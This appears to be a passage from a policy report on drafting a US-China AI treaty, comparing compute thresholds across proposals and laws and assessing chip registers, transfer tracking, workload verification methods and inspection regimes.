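The table combines the thresholds that Koopmanschap and Barten collected with those in Miotti's treaty and in two existing laws. Three of the proposals have not been mentioned earlier in this report. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes a global "pause button" for AI development. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025) is a policy plan. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues for stopping short of general AI that could replace people.

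| Source | Prohibits training above (FLOP) | Regulates training above (FLOP) | Limits on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴; post-training above 10²³ | 10²² | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Miotti, 2023 treaty | 10²⁴ | 10²¹ | None |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | None | None |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | Ban above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s; licence above 10¹⁷ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | Ban above 10²⁰ FLOP/s; licence above 10¹⁸ |
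| EU AI Act | None | 10²⁵ | None |
| California's SB 53 | None | 10²⁶ | None |

At the H100's rated speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the speed limits in *A Narrow Path* would require a licence for about 100 chips and ban more than about 10,000. Aguirre's limits are ten times higher.

Neither the EU AI Act nor SB 53 prohibits training a model. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. SB 53 uses 10²⁶ operations to decide which developers must meet its transparency requirements. A treaty drafter who borrows either figure for a ban would be using it for a purpose its legislators never considered.

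Leading developers rarely publish their training compute, so it is hard to say exactly where the frontier is now. Ansari reports that the computation behind frontier models has doubled roughly every six months. GPT-4 passed 10²⁵ FLOP in early 2023. If the largest training runs have doubled every six months since then, they would have grown 128-fold by late 2026, to a little over 10²⁷ FLOP. This extrapolation could easily be wrong by a factor of several in either direction.

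On that estimate, a limit of 10²⁷ would roughly freeze the largest runs at their present size, while 10²⁴ would cut them to about a thousandth of it. MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ was a much smaller cut relative to some of the strong open models of 2025. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. They expected models of that size to be safe with the algorithms of the time, and set the limit slightly lower to leave a margin for better algorithms.

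Miotti's own figures rose a thousandfold between the 2023 treaty and *A Narrow Path*. One possible reason is that a ban at 10²⁴ had become much more disruptive by 2025, when between 50 and 100 models had passed that level. His treaty would have made it illegal even to possess them, a ban that would be almost impossible to enforce because anyone can download the weights of many of these models. MIRI's revision avoids this problem by allowing people to keep using existing models and restricting further training on them.

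### What the thresholds mean in chips and days

Suppose each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Sixteen of them would reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days and 10²⁴ in about five years. A data centre with 10,000 such chips would reach 10²⁴ in about three days.

| Total FLOP | 16 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 18 days | 42 minutes | 4 minutes |
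| 10²³ | 6 months | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10²⁴ | 5 years | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 50 years | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ | 500 years | 9.5 months | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ | 5,000 years | 8 years | 9.5 months |

These figures assume that the chips run without interruption and that the larger clusters are as efficient as the small one, which favors the larger clusters. The figures also depend on the number format. Scher and colleagues assume that chips run at 50% of their rated speed and use 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast as 16-bit. Under those assumptions, 16 chips would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. A treaty annex should state such assumptions, because two competent engineers could otherwise reach very different estimates for the same cluster.

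The calculation explains why MIRI would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Their owners could pass the 10²² threshold without telling anyone, but reaching the outright ban at 10²⁴ would be impractically slow. The post-training limit of 10²³ would be fairly easy to break. Sixteen unmonitored chips, worth about half a million dollars, could reach it in six months, or about ten weeks on MIRI's assumptions. Miotti's lower threshold of 10²¹ would be even harder to police, since a single H100 could pass it in about a month.

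The threshold also determines how small a hidden site the parties must be able to find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that states could mostly detect undeclared sites of about 10,000 H100s if the owner did not try to conceal them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. A hidden site of 10,000 chips would take eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP but only three days to reach 10²⁴. Even a site with 1,000 chips, which might look like an ordinary commercial building from outside, could reach 10²⁴ in a month. A low limit leaves a wider safety margin but relies much more on inspections and informants. A state that doubts it could find small sites therefore has a reason to prefer a higher limit, even if it is as worried about AI as MIRI is.

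### Deciding what counts

MIRI's revision and Miotti's treaty both ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, but they count different operations. Miotti's treaty defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Developers mostly train in 16-bit or 8-bit formats, so on a literal reading much of their training would not count. MIRI's revision, by Scher and colleagues, counts either the operations in the format used or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer can't lower its count by changing format. SB 53 counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so it includes computation that a floating-point count would miss.

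A clause also has to specify which computations belong to the same model. Ansari cites a RAND calculation that a developer could in theory disguise the training of BLOOM, an open language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, as 58 separate runs of 10²² FLOP each. MIRI's revision defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, but it has no explicit rule for adding up successive runs on the same weights. A developer could stop just short of a limit, start again from the saved model and claim that the second run was new. An inspector would probably call this evasion, but the treaty text should specify whether the two runs count as one.

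Existing law does better here. The EU AI Act refers to the cumulative computation used to train a model, and SB 53 counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original run. A treaty could do the same, and it should also specify whether to count the compute a model uses to generate attempts during reinforcement learning, which MIRI's definition leaves open to interpretation.

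Many existing models are already above 10²⁴ FLOP, so under cumulative counting even a little further training would break MIRI's limit. The revision therefore gives these models a separate allowance. A workable rule might count all computation for new models and, for older ones, only the computation added after the agreement enters into force.

### How a fixed number weakens

Algorithms improve even when the amount of computation stays the same. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If this continued, the amount needed after *t* years would be:

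computation needed after *t* years = computation needed today ÷ 3ᵗ

After three years, a developer legally limited to 10²⁴ FLOP could build what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. To keep blocking the same capabilities, the parties would have to lower the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in a little over four years. They would also have to reduce the maximum size of an unmonitored cluster from 16 H100s to less than one in three years. By the same arithmetic, the strictest and most permissive limits in the table are a little over six years of progress apart.

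The factor of three is an average of past progress, and individual advances can be much larger. According to the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. That is nearly two years of average progress, and it would have arrived with little warning. This is the main reason MIRI's drafts restrict some AI research as well as training. Without such restrictions, Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

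Post-training weakens the limit in a different way. Ansari notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in pre-training. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, 1% is 10²³ FLOP, which is MIRI's post-training limit. The limit would therefore allow most ordinary fine-tuning of such a model and block only unusually heavy post-training. It will work less well if developers learn to get large improvements from small runs, which a cap on FLOP can't prevent.

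Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", is harder to deal with. The student picks up some of the teacher's ability at a fraction of the cost. Ansari describes a loophole in which a company trains a teacher above a regulatory threshold, never releases it, and sells a student that falls below the threshold. This could work against a rule that applies only when a company puts a model on the market, but not against a treaty that bans the training itself, because training the teacher would already be a violation. Treaty clauses should therefore apply from the start of training.

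Under MIRI's revision, a developer could still use an existing frontier model to generate training data for a new and much smaller one. Generating the data is inference, so it might not count towards the new model's total. However, any run above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, and the developer would have to show inspectors the training data. The technical body could leave distillation off the list. Neither safeguard would apply to runs below 10²² FLOP.

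A finished model can also become more capable without any training. Developers can let it reason for longer, have it make many attempts and choose the best, or give it better tools. A training limit does not cover any of this. The only real protection is to set the limit low enough that a model below it stays safe even after people find better ways to use it. This is a good argument for a wide margin, but it does not determine how wide the margin should be.

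### Keeping the number up to date

The simplest remedy is a technical annex with its own procedure for changes. The Chemical Weapons Convention has one. If its executive council recommends a technical change, the change is approved unless a party objects within 90 days, in which case the conference of all the parties decides. Under the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances, the parties can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the decision binds even those who voted against it. The United States and China would be unlikely to accept being outvoted on AI, but a wider treaty for other states could use such a rule.

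Scher and colleagues let the head of the technical body change a threshold immediately if delay would be dangerous. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, and either the United States or China can block it. They say requiring consensus protects against pressure to relax the limits, but it also makes the limits harder to tighten. As algorithms improve, an unchanged threshold allows more capable models every year, so a state that wanted a looser limit would only have to refuse every revision. Under the earlier draft, a majority of the council could have lowered the limit over either country's objections.

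Scheduled reviews at least force the parties to discuss the limit. Miotti would hold one every year in Geneva, while MIRI's revision calls for a review conference every three years and suggests the interval might need to be shorter. If algorithms improve threefold each year, a limit becomes three times weaker between yearly reviews and 27 times weaker between three-yearly ones. It would become 243 times weaker over the five-year cycle of the NPT, which partly inspired MIRI's clause. A year is about the longest sensible interval between reviews of the limit, even if the rest of the treaty needs a full review less often.

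A review can still end without a decision, so the parties could agree on a default, for example that the limit falls to a third of its previous value each year unless the council decides otherwise. A state that wanted to keep the old figure would then have to persuade the other side. None of MIRI's drafts contains such a rule. Ansari notes that the EU AI Act also lets regulators update its threshold without giving them a formula. An automatic reduction would be risky if progress turned out slower than expected, and the parties would soon have to detect very small clusters, so they might want the rule to expire after two or three years.

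Some European discussion has favoured raising the EU threshold. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to move it from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. The EU threshold is meant to identify the most capable models, but as developers build larger ones, it covers more models that are no longer exceptional. A treaty meant to prevent a particular level of danger has to lower its threshold as algorithms improve. A drafter who copies an updating clause from one kind of law into the other could easily move the threshold the wrong way.

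Capability tests come closer to measuring what the parties care about. Under MIRI's revision, the technical body could test models that developers had trained within the limits and use the results to revise the thresholds. It could also examine saved versions of a model during training and order a pause if they showed worrying abilities. But tests reveal little until a model is at least partly trained, and by the time a finished model fails one, someone may already have copied it. Tests also cover only the models that a state has declared.

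Tests therefore work better for correcting a compute limit than for replacing one. If models trained with 5 × 10²³ FLOP began to show abilities that the parties had expected only above 10²⁴ FLOP, the council would have specific evidence for lowering the limit. The EU AI Act combines the two differently. It presumes that a model above its compute threshold has high-impact capabilities, but the provider can argue that it does not. A treaty could allow similar exceptions for specialised systems, such as a large weather model, as long as the state applied before training began.

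### Which definitions and figures are likely to be reused

The two-level structure has the best prospects. Miotti's treaty, MIRI's drafts, *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's proposal all prohibit training above one threshold and regulate it above a lower one. Negotiators can keep this structure whatever thresholds they choose, and can start with only the lower one if they are not ready for a ban.

The definition of training compute is nearly as easy to reuse. The best version would combine MIRI's rule on number formats with the cumulative counting used in the EU AI Act and SB 53. Companies already calculate their totals for European or Californian regulators, though China may want the definition to reflect its own rules too.

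MIRI's unit for hardware may be harder to agree on. The H100-equivalent is convenient, but it is based on one American company's chip, which will soon be obsolete. Scher and colleagues also express it as total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores 15,840. American officials know this measure well because US export controls use it. Chinese delegates may dislike it, even if they have no technical objection, because those controls were written to keep advanced chips away from China.

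The thresholds most likely to reappear are 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, because legislators have already adopted them. They would suit an agreement to notify other states of large training runs. MIRI's 10²⁴ has appeared only in drafts by outside experts, and a ban at that level would stop most of what the leading companies now do. It could still become a serious option if governments came to share MIRI's view of the danger, perhaps after an accident. The definition of superintelligence as an AI that could destroy humanity is less likely to be adopted in any circumstances, because a state that signed it would be endorsing MIRI's account of the risk.

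A first agreement between the United States and China might need only one sentence, such as "Each Party shall notify the other Party before any person under its jurisdiction begins training that is expected to bring the cumulative training compute of a model above the amount in Annex A." Annex A would contain the compute threshold, the rules for counting compute and the date of the next review. The parties could later turn this sentence into a ban by replacing the duty to notify with a duty to prevent.

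## Writing clauses on declarations and monitoring of chips

A duty to notify other states of large training runs leaves each government to report on its own companies. Other states can check those reports only if they know where the chips are, where new ones go and what they all compute. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise divide verification into finding existing chips, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and making sure that monitored chips do nothing prohibited. The treaty needs a separate duty for each task, because states can check some much better than others.

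### Declaring the chips that already exist

Article V of MIRI's November 2025 draft, by Scher and colleagues, gives each party 120 days from entry into force to send the technical body "a register of their CCCs". A CCC, or covered chip cluster, is any set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. The register lists the chips' location, type and quantity, the links between them, and their serial numbers "where available". Each party must update it at least every 90 days.

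Companies own most of the chips, so the register, like a training limit, depends on domestic law. For example, the US Congress passed a law in 1998 to bind American companies to the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The definition of a cluster needs more work. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are co-located, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together on a job. Internet connections outside data centres are normally slower than 25 gigabits a second, so few people would cross that threshold by accident. The co-location rule is much broader. Scher and colleagues count three servers of eight H100s in one building as a cluster. Taken literally, the rule applies even if three university laboratories own one server each and never connect them. An annex should specify whether "co-located" means in the same room, building or campus.

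Serial numbers make the register checkable without a full count. Suppose a site declares 10,000 chips and 1% of them are no longer there. If inspectors pick *n* serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, the chance that at least one is missing is about:

chance of detection = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

With 300 chips the chance is 95%. This works only if every chip has a number, so "where available" is too weak. The parties could attach their own tags to chips that lack one. The type of chip and the links matter too, because they show how much training the site could do.

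A state could use a register of every large data centre to choose targets. Scher and colleagues propose gathering chips into fewer places partly so that other states could disable them more easily if a party broke the agreement. Governments will therefore probably insist on keeping the register secret. The START treaty of 1991 is a precedent, because the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic weapons under a separate classified agreement.

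Article V goes beyond a register and requires parties to consolidate all their clusters into declared facilities, also within 120 days. It suggests that inspectors should be able to reach each facility from an international airport within 12 hours. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger centre and use them remotely. According to the draft's notes, locating large data centres might take days or weeks, but consolidation could take longer because someone may have to build the space first. The two duties should therefore have different deadlines, and a government unwilling to consolidate could still accept the register. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a registry of chip locations and only MIRI's draft includes consolidation.

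### How much of a register others could check

Outsiders already know a good deal about who owns AI chips, but much less about where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. But the facilities Epoch AI has identified hold only 15% of the chips. It looked for large sites using public sources, so a government with an intelligence service should be able to locate more.

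Koopmanschap and Barten's limit of about 10,000 H100s for finding undeclared sites rests mainly on satellite images, which reliably reveal data centres only above about 10 megawatts (MW), roughly the power that a site of that size draws. The 10 MW threshold comes from a single open analysis, whose software recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. However, the number of candidates also rises quickly as the sites get smaller. One estimate is that there are 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. These counts exclude other buildings that use similar amounts of power.

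This is why Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detecting undeclared capacity will be the first part of verification to fail as thresholds drop. Active concealment would make detection even harder. They do not rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. Scher and colleagues are slightly more hopeful about what states could find, but admit that finding clusters near their limit of 16 H100s is "likely to be challenging".

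The draft therefore requires states to declare clusters about 600 times smaller than those other states can reliably find for themselves. Below 10,000 chips, the register depends mostly on each government's honesty and competence, supported by sales records, whistleblowers and inspections. A low declaration threshold is still useful because a false entry is a clear breach if discovered, whereas a state with no duty to declare a site can say it was never asked to. But the parties should not treat a register of small clusters as evidence that no others exist, even if it looks complete.

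A two-level register would reflect this better. Parties could list each site above, say, 1,000 H100s with its full details, and report smaller clusters only as a total for each owner. The United States set a much higher threshold in Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which required reports on clusters that had very fast networking and a capacity above 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at their rated speed. President Trump's administration revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari regards it as evidence that such reporting is practical to administer, but nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if an operator wanted to mislead.

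### Tracking new chips from factory to data centre

A chip register goes out of date when chips are moved. Scher and colleagues deal with this by requiring parties to give the technical body at least 14 days' notice of "any planned transfer of AI chips", whether domestic or international. The body must approve the transfer, and inspectors may watch it. For international shipments, the sending and receiving states must also coordinate the route, the custody of the chips and their receipt. Broken chips "continue to be treated as functional chips" until the technical body has arranged to certify their destruction.

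The rule on broken chips may look fussy, but it makes simple bookkeeping possible. The IAEA does something similar with nuclear material:

expected stock = last declared stock + chips received − chips sent away − chips certified as destroyed

If a site declared 50,000 chips, received 8,000, sent away 3,000 and destroyed 500, it should have 54,500. An inspector who finds 54,100 can ask what happened to the other 400. If the operator could write off chips as defective, it could explain away almost any gap. Chips can be counted individually, so they are easier to account for than plutonium in a reprocessing plant, where measurement errors alone can produce a discrepancy.

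The transfer rule has no minimum size, and the draft's definition of an AI chip can include hardware that someone has repurposed for AI. But another paragraph requires only "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of chips outside large clusters, so it isn't clear whether a shop would need international approval to sell one powerful graphics card. A better clause would apply to transfers above a stated capacity, and to repeated smaller transfers that bring one recipient above that capacity within a year.

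The second problem is the approval requirement, which would let the United States block deliveries of chips from a Chinese factory to a Chinese data centre, and give China the same power over deliveries within the United States. Neither country is likely to agree to this. Requiring advance notice instead would work almost as well for record-keeping.

Tracking has to begin where chips are made, and this is easier because few companies make them or their key components. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the specialised packaging for frontier AI chips. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Monitors at a handful of plants could therefore record each chip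 at fabrication, follow it through testing and packaging, and confirm that it is installed in a declared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this sufficient with current technology, partly because states could halt production if tracking failed. They say MIRI's draft would halt production at any plant the parties can't track.

Their judgement is about engineering, and it assumes that governments carry out the measures properly. It doesn't cover how American officials would confirm that China was tracking the output of its own chip plants, or how Chinese officials would confirm the same of the United States. That question will become more important as China makes more of its own chips.

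Concentration also makes the clause hard to write as a deal between two countries. Of the five companies named above, only Micron is American and none is Chinese. A treaty between Washington and Beijing would not bind South Korea or the Netherlands, and China would not accept Taiwan as a party. Scher and colleagues suggest following nuclear practice. Taiwan is outside the NPT, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. A similar arrangement could cover TSMC, although Beijing would have to tolerate it. Washington and Beijing could start a register of existing chips by themselves, but factory tracking needs at least three other governments or authorities from the start.

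### Checking where a chip has gone

Export controls have created a need to know whether a chip is still where its buyer said it would be. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes two checks that no government yet uses for this purpose. In one, the authorities pick chips at random and tell their owners to return them at short notice. An owner who has resold the chips will struggle to produce them. The sampling arithmetic is the same as for serial numbers. The paper rates the method as relatively invasive because the owner temporarily loses the use of the chips.

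The other check uses the delay in a chip's reply to a message. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, and times the response. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km in a millisecond, so:

maximum distance = round-trip time × 200,000 km/s ÷ 2

A reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds comes from a chip no more than 1,000 km away. Messages from several servers narrow the area further. Network delays make the chip look further away than it is, so the method can often confirm the country but not the building. It is less invasive than a return request because the chip stays in use.

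*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* argues that testing these methods on exports would prepare them for later international agreements. This is partly right, because engineers would learn how often the checks fail in ordinary use. But the Chinese government will not see a tool previously used for American export controls as neutral. According to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026), Nvidia faced a rebuke in 2025 after American lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely, and China remains sceptical of Western verification technology. A treaty version would need servers that both sides trust, perhaps in third countries, and an explicit ban on using the location check to disable a chip.

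### Establishing what the chips compute

Scher and colleagues define chip-use verification by its purpose, as methods that "differentiate acceptable and prohibited activities", whatever technology they use. This is sensible, since a clause that named a particular device would soon be obsolete. But the definition does not specify what an operator must prove.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), whose authors come from China and several other countries, examines how broad goals of AI governance can become "concrete, checkable claims". A goal such as "no dangerous training" might become a claim that inspectors can test, for example that the 20,000 chips in a certain building ran only the jobs on an attached list during March.

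The paper distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and treats them as complementary. Several checks could fit more than one category, so classifying them takes some judgement.

| Approach | Checks | What they can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Operators' records, inspectors, cameras | Whether the site and its records match the declaration | Mostly available now |
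| Proof | Rerunning declared work, cryptographic evidence of training | Whether a declared job was what the operator said it was | In development |
| Infrastructure | Power and network measurements, functions built into chips | How much the chips did, and possibly whether they did anything undeclared | Coarse measurements now; chip functions need research |

Records are the easiest place to start. For billing, cloud companies already log which chips a customer uses, for how long, and with how much power and network traffic. Ansari rates this kind of monitoring as deployable now. But each company's records cover only its own machines, so nobody sees the total for a customer who uses several providers or also owns chips.

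**Power measurements** give a second estimate of how much work a site did. An H100 with its share of the supporting equipment draws about one kilowatt. At 40% of its rated speed, it performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for each kilowatt-hour:

estimated compute = electricity used in kilowatt-hours × 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

A site with 10,000 of these chips uses about 21.6 million kilowatt-hours in 90 days, enough for 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If its operator declares only 10²⁴ FLOP of training, the operator should be able to explain what the rest of the electricity was used for. Newer chips do more computation per kilowatt-hour, so inspectors need the chip types listed in the register to do this calculation.

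Electricity use doesn't show what the computation was for. Climate models and molecular simulations can also keep a cluster busy for weeks, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake such work for training. Measuring network traffic, which is heavy during training, and the activity inside each processor helps tell them apart. Software that combined such signals identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs.

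Software that monitors chips for prohibited training runs can raise far more false alarms than correct ones, because such runs may be rare. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 jobs a month, ten of them prohibited, and the software wrongly flags 5% of the innocent jobs. Inspectors would get about 500 false alarms for at most ten real cases. Researchers have tested the software with cooperative operators, but nobody has systematically measured its accuracy against operators who try to mislead it. A treaty should therefore let inspectors use the software's results to decide what to examine next, but should not count a flag as a breach by itself.

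**Network fingerprints** address a harder question, whether the operator's list of jobs is complete. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from data, and even a tiny change to the data produces a different code. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes using equipment outside the chips to fingerprint all data that enters or leaves a cluster. The operator would use these fingerprints to show an auditor that the cluster ran no undeclared work. The method doesn't need a processor that both sides trust, which would be a great advantage in an agreement between the United States and China. It doesn't establish whether the declared work was allowed or was what the operator claimed.

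Completeness is also a problem when checking what models do for their users. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that many AI companies already scan their models' inputs and outputs for prohibited uses. Adding a category such as restricted AI research would be fairly easy, but proving to foreign inspectors that the scans covered every input and output would be much harder.

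**Rerunning declared work** tests whether the list is true. The operator keeps the inputs, model version and settings for each job. An auditor reruns a few randomly chosen pieces of the work and compares the results. If an operator had logged a training run as answering customers' questions, the rerun would produce different outputs. Free Times reports that the company Amodo Design is developing a version of this method. A small sample is enough, for the same reason that checking 300 serial numbers can replace checking 10,000. Different types of chips can give slightly different answers to the same calculation, so a technical annex would have to specify how closely the results must match.

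Rerunning also requires the model and its data, which developers want to protect. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have verified, where programs could examine secret material and release only the result. They would combine it with purpose-built verification hardware in ordinary data centres. No two rival states have built such a data centre, so treaty drafters can't assume that one exists.

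**Cryptographic evidence of a training run** lets a developer commit to a record before anyone asks to see it. During training, the developer saves copies of the model's weights at intervals and gives the other party a fingerprint of each. A copy of a 400-billion-parameter model takes up about 800 gigabytes, but its fingerprint can be 32 bytes long and reveals nothing useful about the model. Months later, an auditor can ask for two successive copies, check that they match their fingerprints, and repeat the training between them to see whether the first leads to the second. The developer can't change the record afterwards without changing the fingerprints. The method can verify only runs that the developer recorded. Ansari counts proof of training among the least mature mechanisms, although four of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include it.

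**Functions built into chips** would reduce the need for on-site inspectors. Ansari describes three designs for counting a chip's operations. The first spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip, which stop working once the owner has used up a licensed allowance. Even 10,000 of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. The second puts a separate processor in a sealed case with the chip to monitor everything that goes in and out. This would be easier to protect, but might slow the chip down. The third uses the performance counters that H100s already have. It is the cheapest option, but also the easiest to tamper with, because engineers designed the counters to find faults.

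Ansari suggests using the existing counters for domestic rules, where operators mostly cooperate, and sealed processors where the stakes are higher. He would accept hardware that shows signs of tampering, as IAEA seals do, instead of requiring hardware that nobody can break into. That standard is sensible for a treaty because a broken seal gives inspectors a reason to ask questions. Leading chip companies would still need between 18 months and four years to develop such functions, and another four years to get them into enough data centres. Scher and colleagues are more optimistic and think engineers could retrofit existing chips in one or two years if the parties were already tracking those chips.

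### What the feasibility studies agree on

The studies appear to disagree. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that states can control declared chips with current methods. Ansari, who assessed 20 hardware mechanisms in April 2026, finds that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least developed. The July 2025 Oxford report by Harack and colleagues falls in between, forecasting five years' work.

The studies disagree mostly because they define success differently. Koopmanschap and Barten accept the use of inspectors who stay on site and, as a last resort, cutting the power to the building. They report that MIRI's draft also allows for a shutdown. If no check gives enough assurance about some chips, the operator switches them off and the parties keep confirming that they are off. A meter can already confirm this. Ansari and the Oxford researchers ask whether outsiders can confirm what chips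 are doing while they keep working, which is far more difficult. David (in Somerville) (2026) connects these two approaches well in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, though he says he is not an expert and relied heavily on AI help. He thinks a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that better verification tools would let them reopen.

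The technical checks mainly determine how expensive an agreement would be. A company that earns billions from running models for customers will fight harder against a treaty that requires it to switch off its chips than against one that requires meters and a few inspectors.

The Oxford timetable also barely covers undeclared sites. If developers learn to spread training over many small data centres, as the timetable assumes, better checks inside declared buildings would not help inspectors find undeclared ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* similarly says that the effectiveness of MIRI's checks on chip use depends on how much of the total stock of chips the monitoring covers.

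*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 report by Baker and colleagues, sets out six layers of verification to compensate for the weakness of individual methods. Free Times, which attributes the idea to RAND researchers, mentions hardware security, network monitoring, whistleblower protection, staff interviews and intelligence gathering. If each of six layers independently missed half of all violations, together they would miss only one in 64. In practice they would not be fully independent, because a small undeclared site is harder to see from above and also has fewer employees who might report it. The calculation is still a good reason not to base a treaty on a single device, and the human sources have the practical advantage of not requiring new technology.

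More layers of verification also expose more secrets. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* argues that AI worsens this problem by letting inspectors infer more from the same logs. Even without any code, a detailed record of power use might show when a rival is preparing a new model. The parties should therefore agree on the least detailed data that would answer each question, and give inspectors more only when they find a discrepancy.

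### What to make binding now

A first treaty could bind the parties to declare every large site, update the register every 90 days and give notice of large transfers of chips. Governments know how to do all three, and existing figures on chip ownership would let the other side notice a large omission. If the treaty limits how many chips may run, the parties can also promise to keep unused chips switched off.

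The same treaty should include a duty to preserve records. This would cost little. Without it, later checks could not cover the treaty's first years, because nobody can rerun a job whose inputs the operator has deleted. The clause might read: "Each Party shall ensure that the operator of every declared site keeps the records listed in Annex B for five years, in a form that permits later verification." Annex B would list the start and end of each large job, the chips it used, the electricity consumed and the fingerprints of saved models. The operator would hold the records itself, so the duty would reveal nothing until the parties agree on who may examine them.

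Rerunning, network fingerprints, cryptographic evidence and functions built into chips should go into a later protocol. Neither side could comply if the treaty required them now, and this would give an excuse to a state that wanted to cheat. The treaty should still commit the parties to start the work, for example by testing the methods together at one data centre in each country within two years. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the existing US-China dialogue to prepare verification measures. Shih and colleagues also call for research that both countries can trust, and for testing with the authorities and companies that would have to operate the system. Chinese engineers could more easily recommend a meter to their government if they had helped to design it.

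Methods for factory tracking exist, but Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would have to take part, so a separate agreement among the producing countries is probably the quickest way to set it up.

Later agreements are most likely to reuse the register and its regular updates, because nearly all the proposals contain a register, arms control treaties have used declarations for a century, and a register works with any threshold. Transfer notices also have good prospects if drafters add a minimum size and drop the approval requirement. The rule on broken chips could be copied almost word for word. MIRI's definition of chip-use verification may also last, since it favours no country's technology. Forced consolidation and a general power to halt production at untracked factories are much less likely to survive.

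How long the parties can wait for the technical protocol depends on what they have agreed to. If they only have to notify each other of training runs, they could tolerate a few years of imperfect checking, because each side could quickly resume anything it had given up. If they have banned large training runs, then until the checks work they would have to choose between switching off most of their large clusters and trusting each other's word about what the clusters are being used for.

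## Writing clauses on inspections, interviews and secrets

Even the simplest checks on chips need people to read meters, match serial numbers and ask what is behind locked doors. Under a treaty between rivals, those people will often work for a foreign government. Drafters have to decide how much notice a site gets before an inspection, who can turn inspectors away and what inspectors can take with them.

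### Four forms of access

Parties can visit declared sites from time to time, keep people or equipment there permanently, demand to see a suspicious site at short notice (a challenge inspection), or watch sites with their own satellites. The table gives typical terms for each. Challenge inspections have two rows because MIRI's version differs sharply from the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

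| Form of access | Notice | Who may refuse | What inspectors may take away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine visits, as under IAEA safeguards | Usually 24 hours to a week; some visits come unannounced | Nobody can refuse a visit, but a state can reject individual inspectors | Measurements, samples and notes from the records |
| Continuous presence, in MIRI's draft | None once monitoring has begun | Nobody, though sensitive sites may have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors | No data or storage devices from sites with monitored training runs |
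| Challenge inspection, Chemical Weapons Convention | 12 hours before inspectors reach the country, then up to 108 hours before they enter the site | Three quarters of the council, within 12 hours | Facts about the suspected breach |
| Challenge inspection, MIRI's draft | 24 hours | The United States or China, even when it is the suspect | Information relevant to the agreement |
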